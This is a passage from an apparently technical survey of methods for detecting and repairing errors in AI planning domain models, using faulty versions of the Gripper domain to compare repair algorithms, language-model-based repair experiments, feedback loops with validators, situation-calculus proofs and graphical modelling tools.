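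If the program isn't given a plan, it has to check after each change whether one exists. Welt and colleagues show that their version of the problem is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself. Finding one of Göbelbecker and colleagues' excuses is also as hard as planning if the excuse may add only a limited number of new objects. If it may add any number, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an excuse exists, because the objects could serve as the memory of an arbitrary computer.

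A list of plans also cannot express a rule about all plans. Sheng and Bercher (2026), in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, let the modeller describe sets of plans with temporal logic and state one of four requirements. The table gives the complexity of repair for each, and every entry is exact (the problem is complete for that class):

| Requirement | Explicit list of plans | Patterns with a length limit | Any pattern |
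|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence with the pattern is a plan | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| No sequence with the pattern is a plan | NP | Σ₂ᵖ | PSPACE |
| Some plan has the pattern | NP | NP | PSPACE |
| All plans have the pattern | PSPACE | PSPACE | PSPACE |

Researchers believe the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ lies strictly between NP and PSPACE. A short pattern can stand for exponentially many sequences, so after guessing a repair, the program still has to check that none of them is a counterexample. The problem in the last row is hard even when the program isn't allowed to change the model, because it includes deciding whether a task has no plan.

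One of Sheng and Bercher's examples is a rule against fault A. They require all plans to satisfy

G(pick → X(¬pick U drop)),

where X means "in the next step" and U means "until". The rule is meant to say that after a pick, the robot must not pick up anything else until it has dropped something. This covers every pair of balls and every order of steps, while a negative plan covers one case.

However, the formula is stricter than intended because it also requires a drop to follow every pick. The example has an empty goal, so every executable sequence counts as a plan, including one that ends with the first pick. Only models in which the robot never picks anything up satisfy the rule, so a repair program enforcing it would have to disable `pick`. The rule G(pick → ¬X(¬drop U pick)) avoids this because it only forbids a second pick before a drop. A mistake in a constraint can do more damage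 than a mistake in a single test plan, since the program changes the model until it satisfies the constraint.

### The case for and against the smallest repair

Most of these methods look for the fewest changes. Without some such limit, a program could make any positive plan valid by deleting all its actions' preconditions and adding the goal facts to the last action's effects. A small repair also keeps most of what the author wrote, which makes sense if most of it was right. The number of edits is also easy to compute, unlike the quality of a model.

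But the size of a repair is weak evidence of whether it is correct. With fault B, four single edits satisfied the positive plan, and three of them were wrong. In the experiments, a quarter to a third of the returned edits did not correct a seeded error. Some of these edits may be harmless, because different edits can have the same effect on plans, but the wrong edits in the Gripper example are clearly harmful. Preferring the smallest repair can also miss errors. If two errors make the same plan fail and one edit is enough to make it succeed, the program returns only that edit.

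Bercher and colleagues conclude that minimising the number of repairs might not lead to the model with the most desirable properties, and consider research on better criteria to be at an early stage. One option is to compare the plans that the models allow instead of their text. For example, a modeller might want a repair that adds plans without removing any. But comparing the sets of plans can be as hard as planning. Another option is to weight each edit, as Gragera and colleagues do for effects that make facts false. Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot could add such weights to their sum without changing the method, but someone still has to choose them. Researchers have also tried using language models to identify plausible edits.

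In their 2023 paper, Lin and colleagues object to judging repairs by seeded errors at all. Outside an experiment, nobody has a list of the errors, so modellers can only say whether they prefer a repair. Lin and colleagues treat the program's output as a suggestion. The modeller rejects edits that make no sense, and the program searches again. This is a fair description of how to use such a program, and it explains why they care so much about speed. The percentages still matter, because they indicate how often the modeller should expect to reject a suggestion.

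A modeller can reject an edit like "the robot loses its position when it picks up a ball" at a glance, but choosing between two plausible edits is harder. To create test plans for their 2025 experiment, Lin and colleagues had a planner search for a plan that is valid in one model but not in another. The same search could compare two candidate repairs. For fault B, it might return the plan in which one gripper picks up both balls. The modeller would then decide whether a gripper can do that, rather than which PDDL edit is right.

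No criterion helps if the right edit is not among the candidates. Lin and colleagues' program cannot change an action's parameters, and Bercher and colleagues list this among the open problems. Suppose Gripper used `(carried ?b)` instead of `(carry ?b ?g)` and its `drop` action had no gripper parameter. With fault B, the correct edit to `drop` would be impossible, and the three remaining edits would all let one gripper hold two balls. The program would return one of them as an optimal repair. None of the methods in this section adds a predicate either, so they cannot add locked doors to a model that has no predicate for them. For hierarchical models, the method in *Modeling Assistance for Hierarchical Planning* (Lin, Höller and Bercher, 2024) can insert missing actions into the recipes that break a task into steps, but only actions the model already contains.

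## Using language models to review and correct a model

With fault B, the missing effect `(free ?g)` in `drop`, and the seven-step plan as the only test, a repair program finds four single edits and has no reason to prefer the right one. A person would pick it immediately, because dropping a ball frees the gripper that held it. The program cannot use this knowledge, since it treats names as arbitrary labels. To a planner or a repair program, these two versions of the faulty `drop` are equivalent:

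```
(:action drop
  :parameters (?b - ball ?r - room ?g - gripper)
  :precondition (and (carry ?b ?g) (at-robby ?r))
  :effect (and (at ?b ?r) (not (carry ?b ?g))))

(:action a3
  :parameters (?x - t1 ?y - t2 ?z - t3)
  :precondition (and (p4 ?x ?z) (p1 ?y))
  :effect (and (p2 ?x ?y) (not (p4 ?x ?z))))
```

A language model has learned from large amounts of text how people use words, so it can suggest the missing effect in the first version from the names alone. The names in the second version give it few clues. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested how much names matter in planning, though not in repair, by replacing every name in a set of planning tasks with a random string. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with their ordinary names and none of the renamed ones.

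### Repairing seeded errors

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher gave 15 language models the damaged competition domains from Lin and colleagues' 2025 experiment. They used 12 of the 15 domains, leaving out two that were older versions of others in the set and MPrime, which has deliberately misleading names.

The experiment used two prompts. The shorter one contains only the flawed domain model and instructions for the language model to work out what each action is meant to do, suggest single edits to preconditions and effects, and justify each edit. The longer prompt adds the positive and negative test plans. Neither prompt allows new predicates, so the experiment does not cover errors like fault C, the locked door.

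They measured precision and recall as Lin and colleagues had, and combined the two into F1:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

It is high only if both are high. The test pass rate is the share of test plans that the repaired planning model classifies correctly. The table shows averages over the 12 domains for three of the language models and the hitting-set program. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran at their highest reasoning effort, which lets them write more intermediate steps before answering.

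| Method | Test plans shown | Precision | Recall | F1 | Test pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting-set program | yes | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| GLM 5.2 | no | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| GLM 5.2 | yes | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | no | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | yes | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

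GLM 5.2 corrected twice as many of the seeded errors as the hitting-set program, without being given any test plans. Adding the plans to the prompt lowered its F1 slightly. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher suggest that reasoning about many long plans at once may be too hard for the models, and some prompts were too long for a model to process. DeepSeek V4 Pro did benefit from the plans. Each model had only one run per domain, so small differences may be chance.

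The scores also depend heavily on the age of the model. At default effort and without test plans, the best model released in 2025 reached an F1 of 0.53, and the best from 2026 reached 0.85. All the models except GPT-4o are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so the experiment does not show what the newest closed models can do.

### Why good edits can fail the tests

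The method with the best edits fails 18% of the tests, while the hitting-set program, whose edits are much worse, passes all of them because it keeps searching until every test succeeds. F1 only compares the edits with the list of seeded errors, and a model that is nearly correct line by line can still give the wrong verdict on most plans.

Gripper with both fault A (`pick` lacks the precondition `(free ?g)`) and fault B is a small example of this. The two tests require that the seven-step plan works and that picking up two balls in a row fails at the second step.

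| Edits | F1 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the precondition `(free ?g)` in `pick` | 0.67 | 1 of 2 |
| Make `pick` delete the robot's position, and remove the precondition of `move` | 0 | 2 of 2 |

The first repair is correct but incomplete. It exposes fault B, so the seven-step plan that the flawed model accepted now fails. The second repair makes no sense, though it happens to pass both tests.

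In a large domain, one missed effect in a common action can make nearly every positive plan fail. This may have happened in Thoughtful, a domain based on the card game solitaire, where the repairs by GLM 5.2 passed only 6% of the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro also passed 6% there in its best setting, but it averaged 92% over all 12 domains, so it must have averaged at least 99% over the other 11. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher rightly conclude that the language models cannot guarantee a repair that satisfies the tests. But a modeller who ran the tests after DeepSeek's repairs in this setting would have seen that the Thoughtful repair had failed, and would have found few failed tests in the other domains.

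### Memory and unfamiliar domains

All 12 domains come from public competitions, and Lin and colleagues put their experimental data online in 2024. A language model that has seen the original file could restore a missing line from memory. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher acknowledge this, and say that only new, unpublished domains can show whether the gains carry over. According to *ALPSBench*, chatbots now often reproduce whole planning domains, including Gripper, without being explicitly asked. GLM 5.2 may have needed no test plans because it remembered the domains or because it understood the names in them, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. For an application with no published model, 0.87 is probably too optimistic.

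In *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars*, Lutalo and Bercher (2026) tested repairs on hierarchical models from a 2024 study by Lin, Höller and Bercher, who had randomly removed actions from the recipes that break tasks into steps. Lutalo and Bercher replaced all names with numbers and labels, which made it much harder for a language model to rely on recall. Given a plan that the repaired model had to allow, OpenAI's o4-mini found suitable insertions in 145 of 156 cases, while the better of two symbolic methods did so in 76 within the 20 minutes allowed. A parser checked every answer.

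So language models can repair some models without meaningful names. But this task was narrower, since the only permitted edit was to insert an action into a recipe, and preconditions and effects played no role. Any insertion that made the plan possible counted as a success, even if it did not restore the original step.

*ALPSBench* tests diagnosis on unfamiliar models with meaningful names. Its creators wrote 24 new domains by hand and used eight of them for 360 questions about single actions, some correct and some with a seeded error. Nine language models answered each question, with these average scores in per cent:

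| Error the question asked about | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Name the wrong or missing predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra line | 83.0 | 69.8 | 54.9 |
| A missing line | 70.5 | 75.3 | 44.5 |
| An extra effect that reverses a precondition | 85.4 | 68.1 | 53.7 |
| Any error | 76.7 | 62.5 | 58.3 |

The researchers conclude that diagnosis became significantly worse when the question did not specify the kind of error. Their averages support this only for multiple choice, where the models scored lowest on the unspecific question. When the models had to name the predicate themselves, they scored highest on it. An unspecific question without answer choices is closest to a real review, and the best model, o4-mini, got 75% of these questions right.

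The language models had the most trouble naming missing lines, such as those behind faults A and B. They did better when the missing line was among the choices, so it may help to ask about specific candidates ("should `drop` make `free` true?") instead of whether anything is missing.

False alarms were more common than misses. On the yes-or-no questions without worked examples, the language models reported an error in 189 of the 648 cases that had none (29%) and missed 50 of 432 errors (12%). At these rates, a review of a domain model with 20 actions, one of them wrong, would usually flag the wrong action along with five or six correct ones. These rates are averages over language models from 2023 to 2025, some of them weak, and a current one should do better.

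### Loops that check each suggestion

A language model can be wrong in either direction, so researchers let it propose changes and use other programs to check them. This approach goes back to *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), which combined a validator with human feedback. In 2024, Caglar and colleagues found that a language model's edits were more reliable when combined with systematic search. *LLMs for AI planning* (2024) reports that GPT-4 could correct some kinds of error in PDDL models, but not consistently, and that it struggled most with semantic errors.

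The newer systems start from a description in words instead of a hand-written model, so their results show what each kind of check contributes, but not how often a loop would find a person's mistakes.

A parser is the simplest check. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu (2026) had nine language models write roughly 100 domain models and returned the parser's error messages, with line numbers, up to three times. When the models wrote one action at a time, the share of legal files rose from 65% to 93%. Type mismatches and cyclic types often remained after the corrections. Allowing more rounds made the files worse overall, which is a reason to limit the number of rounds.

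The next check is whether a planner finds a plan. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends planner failures to several copies of a language model, which debate what to change. The loop stops as soon as any planner solves one particular problem, so a model with fault A would pass. The main measure of success has the same weakness because it counts the test problems for which a planner finds a plan in the generated model. The system scored 95% on this measure across ten competition domains. A separate comparison found that the generated models contained 98% of the true preconditions, so errors like fault A were probably rare in them, but the comparison did not count wrong extra lines.

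Known plans provide a stricter check. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, VAL runs up to ten good plans on each draft, and the language model receives a message about a plan that fails. Because all these plans should work, they cannot expose fault A either. A second kind of feedback can expose it by using landmarks, which here are sets of actions from which every plan must include at least one. In the two-ball task, every plan must include `move room-b room-a`, because the robot has to return for the second ball. With fault A, the planner produces a five-step plan without this move, and the loop reports the omission. The researchers computed the landmarks from the true domain, but a modeller could write one like this without knowing PDDL.

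Each draft was scored by generating plans in both the draft and the true domain, then averaging the share of the true domain's plans that the draft accepts and the share of the draft's plans that the true domain accepts. Being too restrictive lowers a draft's first share, and being too permissive lowers its second. With gpt-5-mini, the average score over eight domains was 54% without feedback, 64% with plan feedback and 71% with landmarks.

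Another version of the program kept all drafts and gave priority to those with the fewest failed plans when choosing which to continue from. This helped on average, but in a hiking domain the score with plan feedback fell from 90% to 67%. With both kinds of feedback and this search method, gpt-5-mini got a perfect score in 34 of 160 attempts, including at least one in every domain.

*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) adds a check that needs no known plans. A second language model reads the planner's plan and the original description, but not the PDDL, and looks for steps that could not work. In a domain where a robot sorts rings on pegs, early drafts often let the robot take a ring from underneath another. These drafts lacked a precondition, an error that neither a parser nor a planner would report. With the reviewer, 93% of the ring problems led to plans that worked in a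 simulator, compared with 40% without it. Over all 106 problems, the share rose from 69% to 90%, although it fell in the Tower of Hanoi domain. The reviewer has to be good enough to notice such errors. When Gemma 4, a smaller model, did all the work, 29% of the problems ended with a plan that failed in the simulator.

### A second reader for a hand-written model

A modeller with a finished draft can use a language model as an inexpensive second reviewer. It can compare the PDDL with a description of the application and list suspicious lines. It can also check a plan for impossible steps without seeing the PDDL, which suits errors that make the planning model too permissive. Such errors were also the most common kind in the hardest *ALPSBench* domains when language models wrote the action schemas.

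A plausible suggestion may still be wrong for the application. If the robot in Gripper had a basket, `pick` would be correct without `(free ?g)`, but a language model might well suggest adding the precondition because of the name "gripper". Someone who knows the robot has to decide, and can turn the decision into a new test plan.

Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher propose combining a symbolic program with a language model, but have not yet built such a system. The program would guarantee that a repair passes all tests, and the language model would rank or filter the candidate repairs by how much sense they make. For example, with fault B and only the seven-step plan, the program would offer its four edits, and the language model should rank the edit to `drop` highest.

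Until such a tool exists, the modeller can apply the suggested edits and rerun all the test plans, including those that passed before. A correct edit can expose another error, as restoring `(free ?g)` in `pick` exposes fault B, so a new failure does not always mean that the last edit was wrong.

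## Checking models written in the situation calculus

Test plans and model checking cover one task at a time, while invariant synthesis covers every task but finds only invariants that fit a few patterns. A modeller who wants to show that a gripper never holds two balls at once in any task needs a language that can state this claim and rules for deriving it from the model. The situation calculus, a logic of actions, provides both. McCarthy introduced it in 1963, and Reiter later gave it the form described here.

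### Situations, fluents and axioms

A situation is a sequence of actions that starts from the initial situation S₀. The term do(*a*, *s*) stands for the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*. A contributor to the *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change* (1997) complained that many people still misunderstood this, and wrote, "It's not a state, it's not a snapshot, it's a history." If the robot picks up ball1 and drops it in the same room, every fact is the same as at the start, but the situation is different. Formulas can refer to all situations at once, and since a plan is also a situation, they can describe plans too.

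A fluent is a predicate whose truth can change. Its last argument is a situation, so free(*g*, *s*) means that gripper *g* is free in *s*. The special predicate poss(*a*, *s*) means that action *a* is possible in *s*. Reiter's basic action theories, which Soutchanski (2026), in *Automated Planning with Incomplete Open World Models*, compares with PDDL, have five parts:

- Initial-state axioms describe S₀.
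- Precondition axioms state when an action is possible, with one axiom per action.
- Successor state axioms state when a fluent is true after an action, with one axiom per fluent.
- Unique names axioms state that different names stand for different actions and objects.
- Foundational axioms are the same for every domain. They arrange the situations in a tree and allow proofs by induction.

These are the precondition axiom for `pick` and the successor state axiom for `free`, leaving out types:

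```
poss(pick(b,r,g), s) ↔ at(b,r,s) ∧ at-robby(r,s) ∧ free(g,s)

free(g, do(a,s)) ↔ ∃b,r (a = drop(b,r,g))
                   ∨ (free(g,s) ∧ ¬∃b,r (a = pick(b,r,g)))
```

By the second axiom, a gripper is free after an action if the action was a drop from this gripper, or if the gripper was already free and the action was not a pick with it. All successor state axioms have this form:

F(*x*, do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ γ⁺ ∨ (F(*x*, *s*) ∧ ¬γ⁻),

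where γ⁺ lists everything that makes the fluent true and γ⁻ everything that makes it false.

Fault A removes `free(g,s)` from the first axiom. Fault B removes the drop from the second, which leaves

```
free(g, do(a,s)) ↔ free(g,s) ∧ ¬∃b,r (a = pick(b,r,g))
```

PDDL groups this information by action, whereas the situation calculus groups it by fluent. That makes fault B easier to notice, because whoever writes this axiom has to consider what makes a gripper free, and the faulty version includes nothing that does. Fault A is as easy to overlook as before.

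PDDL has the unique names axioms built in, but in the situation calculus the author has to write them, which creates a new place for mistakes. If the author forgets to state that ball1 and ball2 are different, the theory allows them to be the same ball, which the robot has already taken to room B. Nobody can then prove that ball2 is still in room A, so nobody can prove that the seven-step plan works.

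### The frame, qualification and ramification problems

Three long-standing problems in this field correspond to three kinds of mistake that authors make.

The frame problem is how to describe what stays the same after an action. In ordinary logic, an axiom about what an action changes implies nothing about the rest of the world. Herzig and Varzinczak (2007), in *Metatheory of actions*, give the example of someone who loads a gun. Without further axioms, it does not follow that this person still has the gun afterwards. An author could write a separate axiom for everything that each action leaves unchanged, but would easily forget some. Successor state axioms make these unnecessary because they list the reasons a fluent can change and rule out all others. If the author forgets a reason, the axiom rules that out too, which is how fault B arises. As Thielscher (1999) notes in *From Situation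 Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, successor state axioms solve only the problem of writing this information down. A program still has to work out, step by step, that each unchanged fact is still true.

The qualification problem is how to list everything that could prevent an action. The ↔ in a precondition axiom commits the author to a complete list, so fault A (the forgotten gripper) and fault C (the locked door) both make the axiom false. Herzig and Varzinczak avoid this commitment by using two laws, one for when an action is certainly possible and one for when it is certainly impossible. In one example, a car will start if, among other things, its battery is above 10 volts, and it will not start below 8 volts. At 9 volts, neither law applies. With a single ↔, the author would have to decide whether 9 volts is enough, and may not know.

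The ramification problem concerns the indirect effects of actions. McIlraith (1997) points out that constraints on states implicitly give actions additional effects and preconditions. Gripper avoids the problem by treating a carried ball as being in no room. Suppose a modeller instead wants every ball to be in a room at all times, and adds the constraint that a carried ball is in the robot's room. Moving the robot should then move the ball. If the axiom for `at` does not mention `move`, the ball stays behind and the constraint is violated. The constraint alone does not determine how to correct the axioms, because it would also hold if a robot carrying a ball could not move.

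### Why a consistent theory can still be wrong

A consistency check finds very few errors in basic action theories. Pirri and Reiter proved in 1999 that such a theory is consistent exactly when its initial-state and unique names axioms are consistent, a result known as relative satisfiability.

The precondition and successor state axioms cannot introduce a conflict because they work like definitions. Only one axiom defines each fluent, and only one defines when each action is possible. In any world that satisfies the initial-state and unique names axioms, the precondition axioms determine which actions are possible, and the successor state axioms determine every fluent after every action. The same axioms then determine each later step.

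Gripper therefore remains consistent with fault A, fault B or both. It would even remain consistent if the author wrote

```
free(g, do(a,s)) ↔ ¬free(g,s)
```

so that every action, including a move, switched every gripper between free and occupied. A consistency check can find an initial state that lists a fact as both true and false. It cannot find one in which the hand is free and also carries ball1, unless another axiom rules out that combination.

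A related check is slightly more useful. Herzig and Varzinczak describe a condition from Pirri and Reiter's work that forbids an action from making the same fluent both true and false in the same case. In a successor state axiom, this means that γ⁺ and γ⁻ must never both be true. The axiom for `free` passes because no action is both a drop and a pick. The axiom for `at-robby` fails because of the move from a room to itself. The successor state axiom hides this conflict by giving the addition precedence, so it is best to compare the two lists directly, before or after combining them into one axiom. This check also misses faults A and B.

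### Proving a constraint by regression

To find the faults, the modeller has to add a claim about the real gripper and try to prove it. Three such claims, or state constraints, are:

```
C1  A free gripper carries nothing:
    ∀g,b  ¬(free(g,s) ∧ carry(b,g,s))

C2  A gripper carries at most one ball:
    ∀g,b1,b2  carry(b1,g,s) ∧ carry(b2,g,s) → b1 = b2

C3  A gripper is free or carries something:
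    ∀g  free(g,s) ∨ ∃b carry(b,g,s)
```

The proof uses induction. The modeller first shows that the constraints hold in S₀, and then that every possible action preserves them. The second step requires reasoning about do(*a*, *s*) using only facts about *s*. Regression does this by replacing each fluent after the action with the right-hand side of its successor state axiom.

Take C2 and the action pick(*x*, *r*, *h*), which picks up ball *x* with gripper *h*. After this action, *h* carries a ball *b* if *b* is *x* or if *h* already carried *b*. For gripper *h*, C2 therefore becomes

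∀*b₁*, *b₂* (*b₁* = *x* ∨ carry(*b₁*, *h*, *s*)) ∧ (*b₂* = *x* ∨ carry(*b₂*, *h*, *s*)) → *b₁* = *b₂*.

This is true exactly when *h* carries no ball other than *x* before the action. The precondition of `pick` guarantees that *h* is free, and by C1 a free gripper carries nothing, so the condition holds and the step is complete.

With fault A, the precondition no longer guarantees that *h* is free, so the proof gets stuck at the condition that *h* must carry no other ball. This unproved condition is more helpful than a failed test plan because it describes what is missing from the axiom for `pick`.

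The proof of C2 relied on C1. The proof of C1 also relies on C2, because after a drop the gripper counts as free, and only C2 ensures that it is not still carrying a second ball. The two constraints can therefore be proved only together. A modeller whose proof fails should consider whether the constraint needs support from another one before changing the model.

The model with fault B passes C1 and C2 but fails C3. Regressing C3 through drop(*x*, *r*, *h*) gives the condition that *h* was already free or carried a ball other than *x*. Since *h* was carrying *x*, C1 and C2 rule out both possibilities. The proof fails at `drop`, the action with the missing effect.

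Programs can do some of this checking. In *Automating Proofs of Integrity Constraints in Situation Calculus*, Bertossi, Pinto and colleagues proved constraints on databases with a theorem prover that supports induction. *Property persistence in the situation calculus* replaces induction with a calculation that repeats until its result stops changing, and each round needs only first-order reasoning.

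### Finding constraints automatically

*Discovering State Invariants* (Fangzhen Lin, 2004; not the Lin of the repair programs) describes a program that looks for constraints by testing candidates that follow common patterns, such as "at most one" (C2), "never both" (C1) and "always one of these" (C3). The user supplies a few small tasks with legal initial states, and the program discards every candidate that is false in some reachable state. It then tests whether each action preserves the remaining candidates in all states with these few objects, including states that the model never reaches. If a candidate fails alone, the program retests it together with constraints it has already found, and finally tests candidates in combination.

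Checking small tasks can be enough to prove that actions preserve a constraint in tasks of any size. Lin proved this for constraints with no existential quantifier ("there is"), in models where actions have simple preconditions and affect only facts about their own arguments. His theorem also gives the number of objects to check, which for C1 and C2 in Gripper is two balls, two rooms and one gripper. If every action preserves C1 and C2 in all states with at most that many objects, then every action preserves them in tasks of any size. C3 contains an existential quantifier, so the theorem gives no limit for it.

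In a block-stacking domain, the program found 13 constraints in 25 seconds on a laptop of the time. In a logistics domain, it found eight in 62 seconds, and every state that satisfies all eight is legal. The block-stacking list was incomplete because it allowed a block to be on top of itself. Ruling this out for towers of any height requires a new predicate, "above", which the program cannot invent.

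Lin's paper also contains a real example of an error like fault B. It prints a successor state axiom for which blocks are clear after the robot stacks one block on another:

```
clear(x, stack(u,v)) ≡ clear(x) ∧ x ≠ v
```

The axiom correctly makes the lower block, *v*, no longer clear, but it does not make the upper block, *u*, clear. The program found, among other constraints, that every block is held, is clear or has a block on it. Under the printed axiom, *u* would be none of these, so the program must have used a corrected version. A modeller who tried to prove this constraint from the printed axiom would find the missing effect at once.

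The method in *Reasoning About State Constraints in the Situation Calculus* automates another part of the proof. When the actions do not preserve a constraint on its own, the method strengthens the constraint until they do. It never confirms a false constraint, but it can fail to confirm a true one.

### Looking for unintended consequences

A modeller can also check whether what a theory implies makes sense. Herzig and Varzinczak developed tests for theories with four kinds of laws. Static laws restrict which states can exist, effect laws describe what actions change, executability laws state when an action is possible, and inexecutability laws state when it is impossible. The tests mainly require that the laws about actions imply no new static laws.

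In one example, a theory contains four laws: a walking turkey is alive, teasing a turkey makes it walk, teasing is always possible, and teasing a dead turkey is impossible. Each law may look acceptable, and the theory is consistent. But the last two laws together imply that the turkey can never be dead.

Gripper has a similar problem if the author writes its effects as separate laws. Moving from a room to the same room would have to both put the robot in that room and remove it from there. This is a contradiction, so the move must be impossible. But the executability law allows the robot to move from any room it is in, so the laws imply that the robot is never in any room.

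Herzig and Varzinczak's algorithm finds implied static laws by taking each executability law and deriving conditions under which the action would be impossible. If an action could be both possible and impossible in the same state, the theory implies a static law that excludes that state. The algorithm reports this law, adds it to the theory, and repeats the search until it finds nothing new. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of laws for an action, although Herzig and Varzinczak expect this number to be small in practice.

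A second test checks for implied inexecutability laws. If the effect laws state that drinking coffee with sugar makes the drinker happy and drinking coffee with salt makes the drinker unhappy, they imply that nobody can drink coffee with both. The modeller has to correct these effect laws. For the robot that moves to its own room, the implied law is sensible, and the modeller can add it. The algorithm cannot distinguish these cases. In another example, about moving along a line of numbers, it reports that one cannot be at two numbers at once, which is true but was missing from the static laws. *Cohesion, coupling and the meta-theory of actions* relates these tests to software engineering principles for dividing a program into modules.

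These tests can find fault A only if the modeller has given the same information twice. Suppose one law permits `pick` whenever the robot and the ball are in the same room, and another forbids it if the gripper is not free. The theory then implies that every gripper is free whenever the robot is in a room with a ball. Reiter's precondition axioms combine the two laws into one, so the two cannot conflict. The modeller would have to add a constraint such as C2 to expose the error.

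### Verifying Golog programs

In some applications, people write the robot's program by hand and use the model to check it. Golog, which Levesque and colleagues introduced in 1997, is a programming language whose basic steps are the actions of a basic action theory. In simplified notation, a program for Gripper could be:

```
while some ball is in room-a:
    choose a ball b in room-a
    pick(b, room-a, hand);  move(room-a, room-b)
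    drop(b, room-b, hand);  move(room-b, room-a)
```

*Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) points out that verification does not require a translation, because the model and the meaning of the program are in the same logic. Early researchers wrote the proofs by hand. In 2008, Claßen and Lakemeyer presented a system that automatically verifies programs that run forever, but the verification does not always finish.

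No program can decide every case, so later researchers looked for restrictions that make verification decidable. According to *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022), Claßen and colleagues found one such set in 2013. Formulas may use only two variables, actions may affect only facts about their own arguments, and programs may not choose an action's arguments freely. The last condition rules out the program above, because it chooses a ball. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2016) proved that verification is also decidable if the number of objects that the facts describe stays below a fixed limit in every situation. New balls could arrive forever, provided that the model dropped all facts about delivered ones.

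Verifying a program can miss faults in the model that don't affect that program. A proof that the Gripper program delivers all the balls would fail with fault B, because the program gets stuck at the second `pick`. The proof would still succeed with fault A, because this program never tries to pick up two balls at once.

### Models with incomplete knowledge

Unlike a PDDL problem, the initial-state axioms of a basic action theory need not list every object or specify whether every fact is true. Soutchanski developed a planner for such models. Its input lists some facts as true and others as false, and the planner treats the rest as unknown. It also allows for objects not named in the input and for actions that create or destroy objects. The user sets a maximum plan length, and a plan counts as a solution only if it works whatever the unknown facts turn out to be.

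For each fluent F, the planner keeps two sets, K_F for cases where F is known to be true and K_¬F for cases where it is known to be false. An action updates both:

K_F := (K_F \ γ⁻) ∪ γ⁺

K_¬F := (K_¬F \ γ⁺) ∪ γ⁻

The first line is the same as the successor formula in PDDL. The second line is necessary because a fact missing from K_F may be false or unknown.

This makes it easier to tell a forgotten `(free hand)` in the initial state from fault B. The two-ball task has no plan in either case, but a query about the hand at the start returns "unknown" if the fact was forgotten, because the information is missing, while a query after the first drop returns "false" with fault B.

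Only the initial state may be incomplete. The precondition and successor state axioms are as definite as before, so faults A and B remain. Allowing an incomplete initial state helps with a locked door only if the model has a predicate for whether a door is locked. If `move` requires an unlocked door and nobody has recorded whether a particular door is locked, the planner will not treat that door as unlocked.

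Soutchanski's main example also contains an error that a consistency check would miss. The task is to serve two people pizza slices of equal size. The text defines the size of a slice as the difference between its two angles, but the printed successor state axiom adds them. In the example plan, Bob gets the slice from 0 to 50 degrees and Sue gets the slice from 50 to 100. Under the axiom, their sizes are 50 and 150, so the plan does not reach the goal. The axioms are still consistent, but running this plan as a positive test would reveal the mistake.

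Soutchanski tested the planner, a prototype, on 20 random problems based on a number game, where the goal is to reach a target by adding or multiplying given numbers. With A\* search, it solved each problem in under 90 seconds. Greedy search was usually faster, but it ran out of memory on one problem and took about seven minutes on another.

### Comparison with PDDL

Röger, Helmert and Nebel showed in 2008 that, for models with a complete initial state, a fragment of PDDL and a restricted form of basic action theory can be translated exactly into each other. A modeller can therefore keep a model in PDDL, derive successor state axioms from it and use them to prove a constraint. If the initial state is incomplete, even for a single predicate with one argument, these translations no longer apply and planning can become much harder.

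Letting a program translate between the situation calculus and PDDL is safer than translating by hand. Soutchanski shows a block-moving action in both languages, but the two versions differ. The situation calculus version forbids moving a block onto itself. The PDDL version requires only that the block's old and new supports differ, so a clear block that stands on another block can end up on top of itself.

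The situation calculus has a clear advantage in what people can state and prove. A regression proof covers every task and every sequence of actions, and a failed proof can show which condition is missing. But if the initial state can be any set of first-order axioms, no program can always decide whether a formula follows from it. Ready-made tools are also scarce. Fangzhen Lin's program and Soutchanski's planner are research prototypes in Prolog, and Herzig and Varzinczak give their algorithms as pseudocode. None of these replaces a PDDL parser, an editor or VAL. For a PDDL modeller, the most practical use of this approach may be to regress two or three important constraints through each action by hand.

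## Modelling tools and what the knowledge-engineering competitions showed

Running test plans, reading a list of invariants and regressing a constraint by hand are ways to look for mistakes in an existing model. Researchers have also built graphical tools that change how people write the model, to keep some mistakes out of it. Two of the best known are GIPO, from the University of Huddersfield, and itSIMPLE, from Brazil. Both entered the first International Competition on Knowledge Engineering for Planning and Scheduling (ICKEPS) in 2005. Knowledge engineering means acquiring, writing, validating and maintaining models, so one might expect the competition to show whether such tools reduce errors.

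### GIPO: objects first, actions second

GIPO stands for Graphical Interface for Planning with Objects. Its users don't start with a list of predicates. They arrange the objects into a tree of types and then, for each type whose objects can change, describe every state that such an object can be in. An object is in exactly one of these states at a time, and an action moves objects from one state to another. In simplified notation, and with a new predicate `busy`, part of Gripper could look like this:

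```
a gripper g is either   free(g)   or   busy(g)
a ball b is either      at(b,r)   or   carry(b,g)

pick(b,r,g):   gripper   free(g)     →  busy(g)
               ball      at(b,r)     →  carry(b,g)

drop(b,r,g):   gripper   busy(g)     →  free(g)
               ball      carry(b,g)  →  at(b,r)
```

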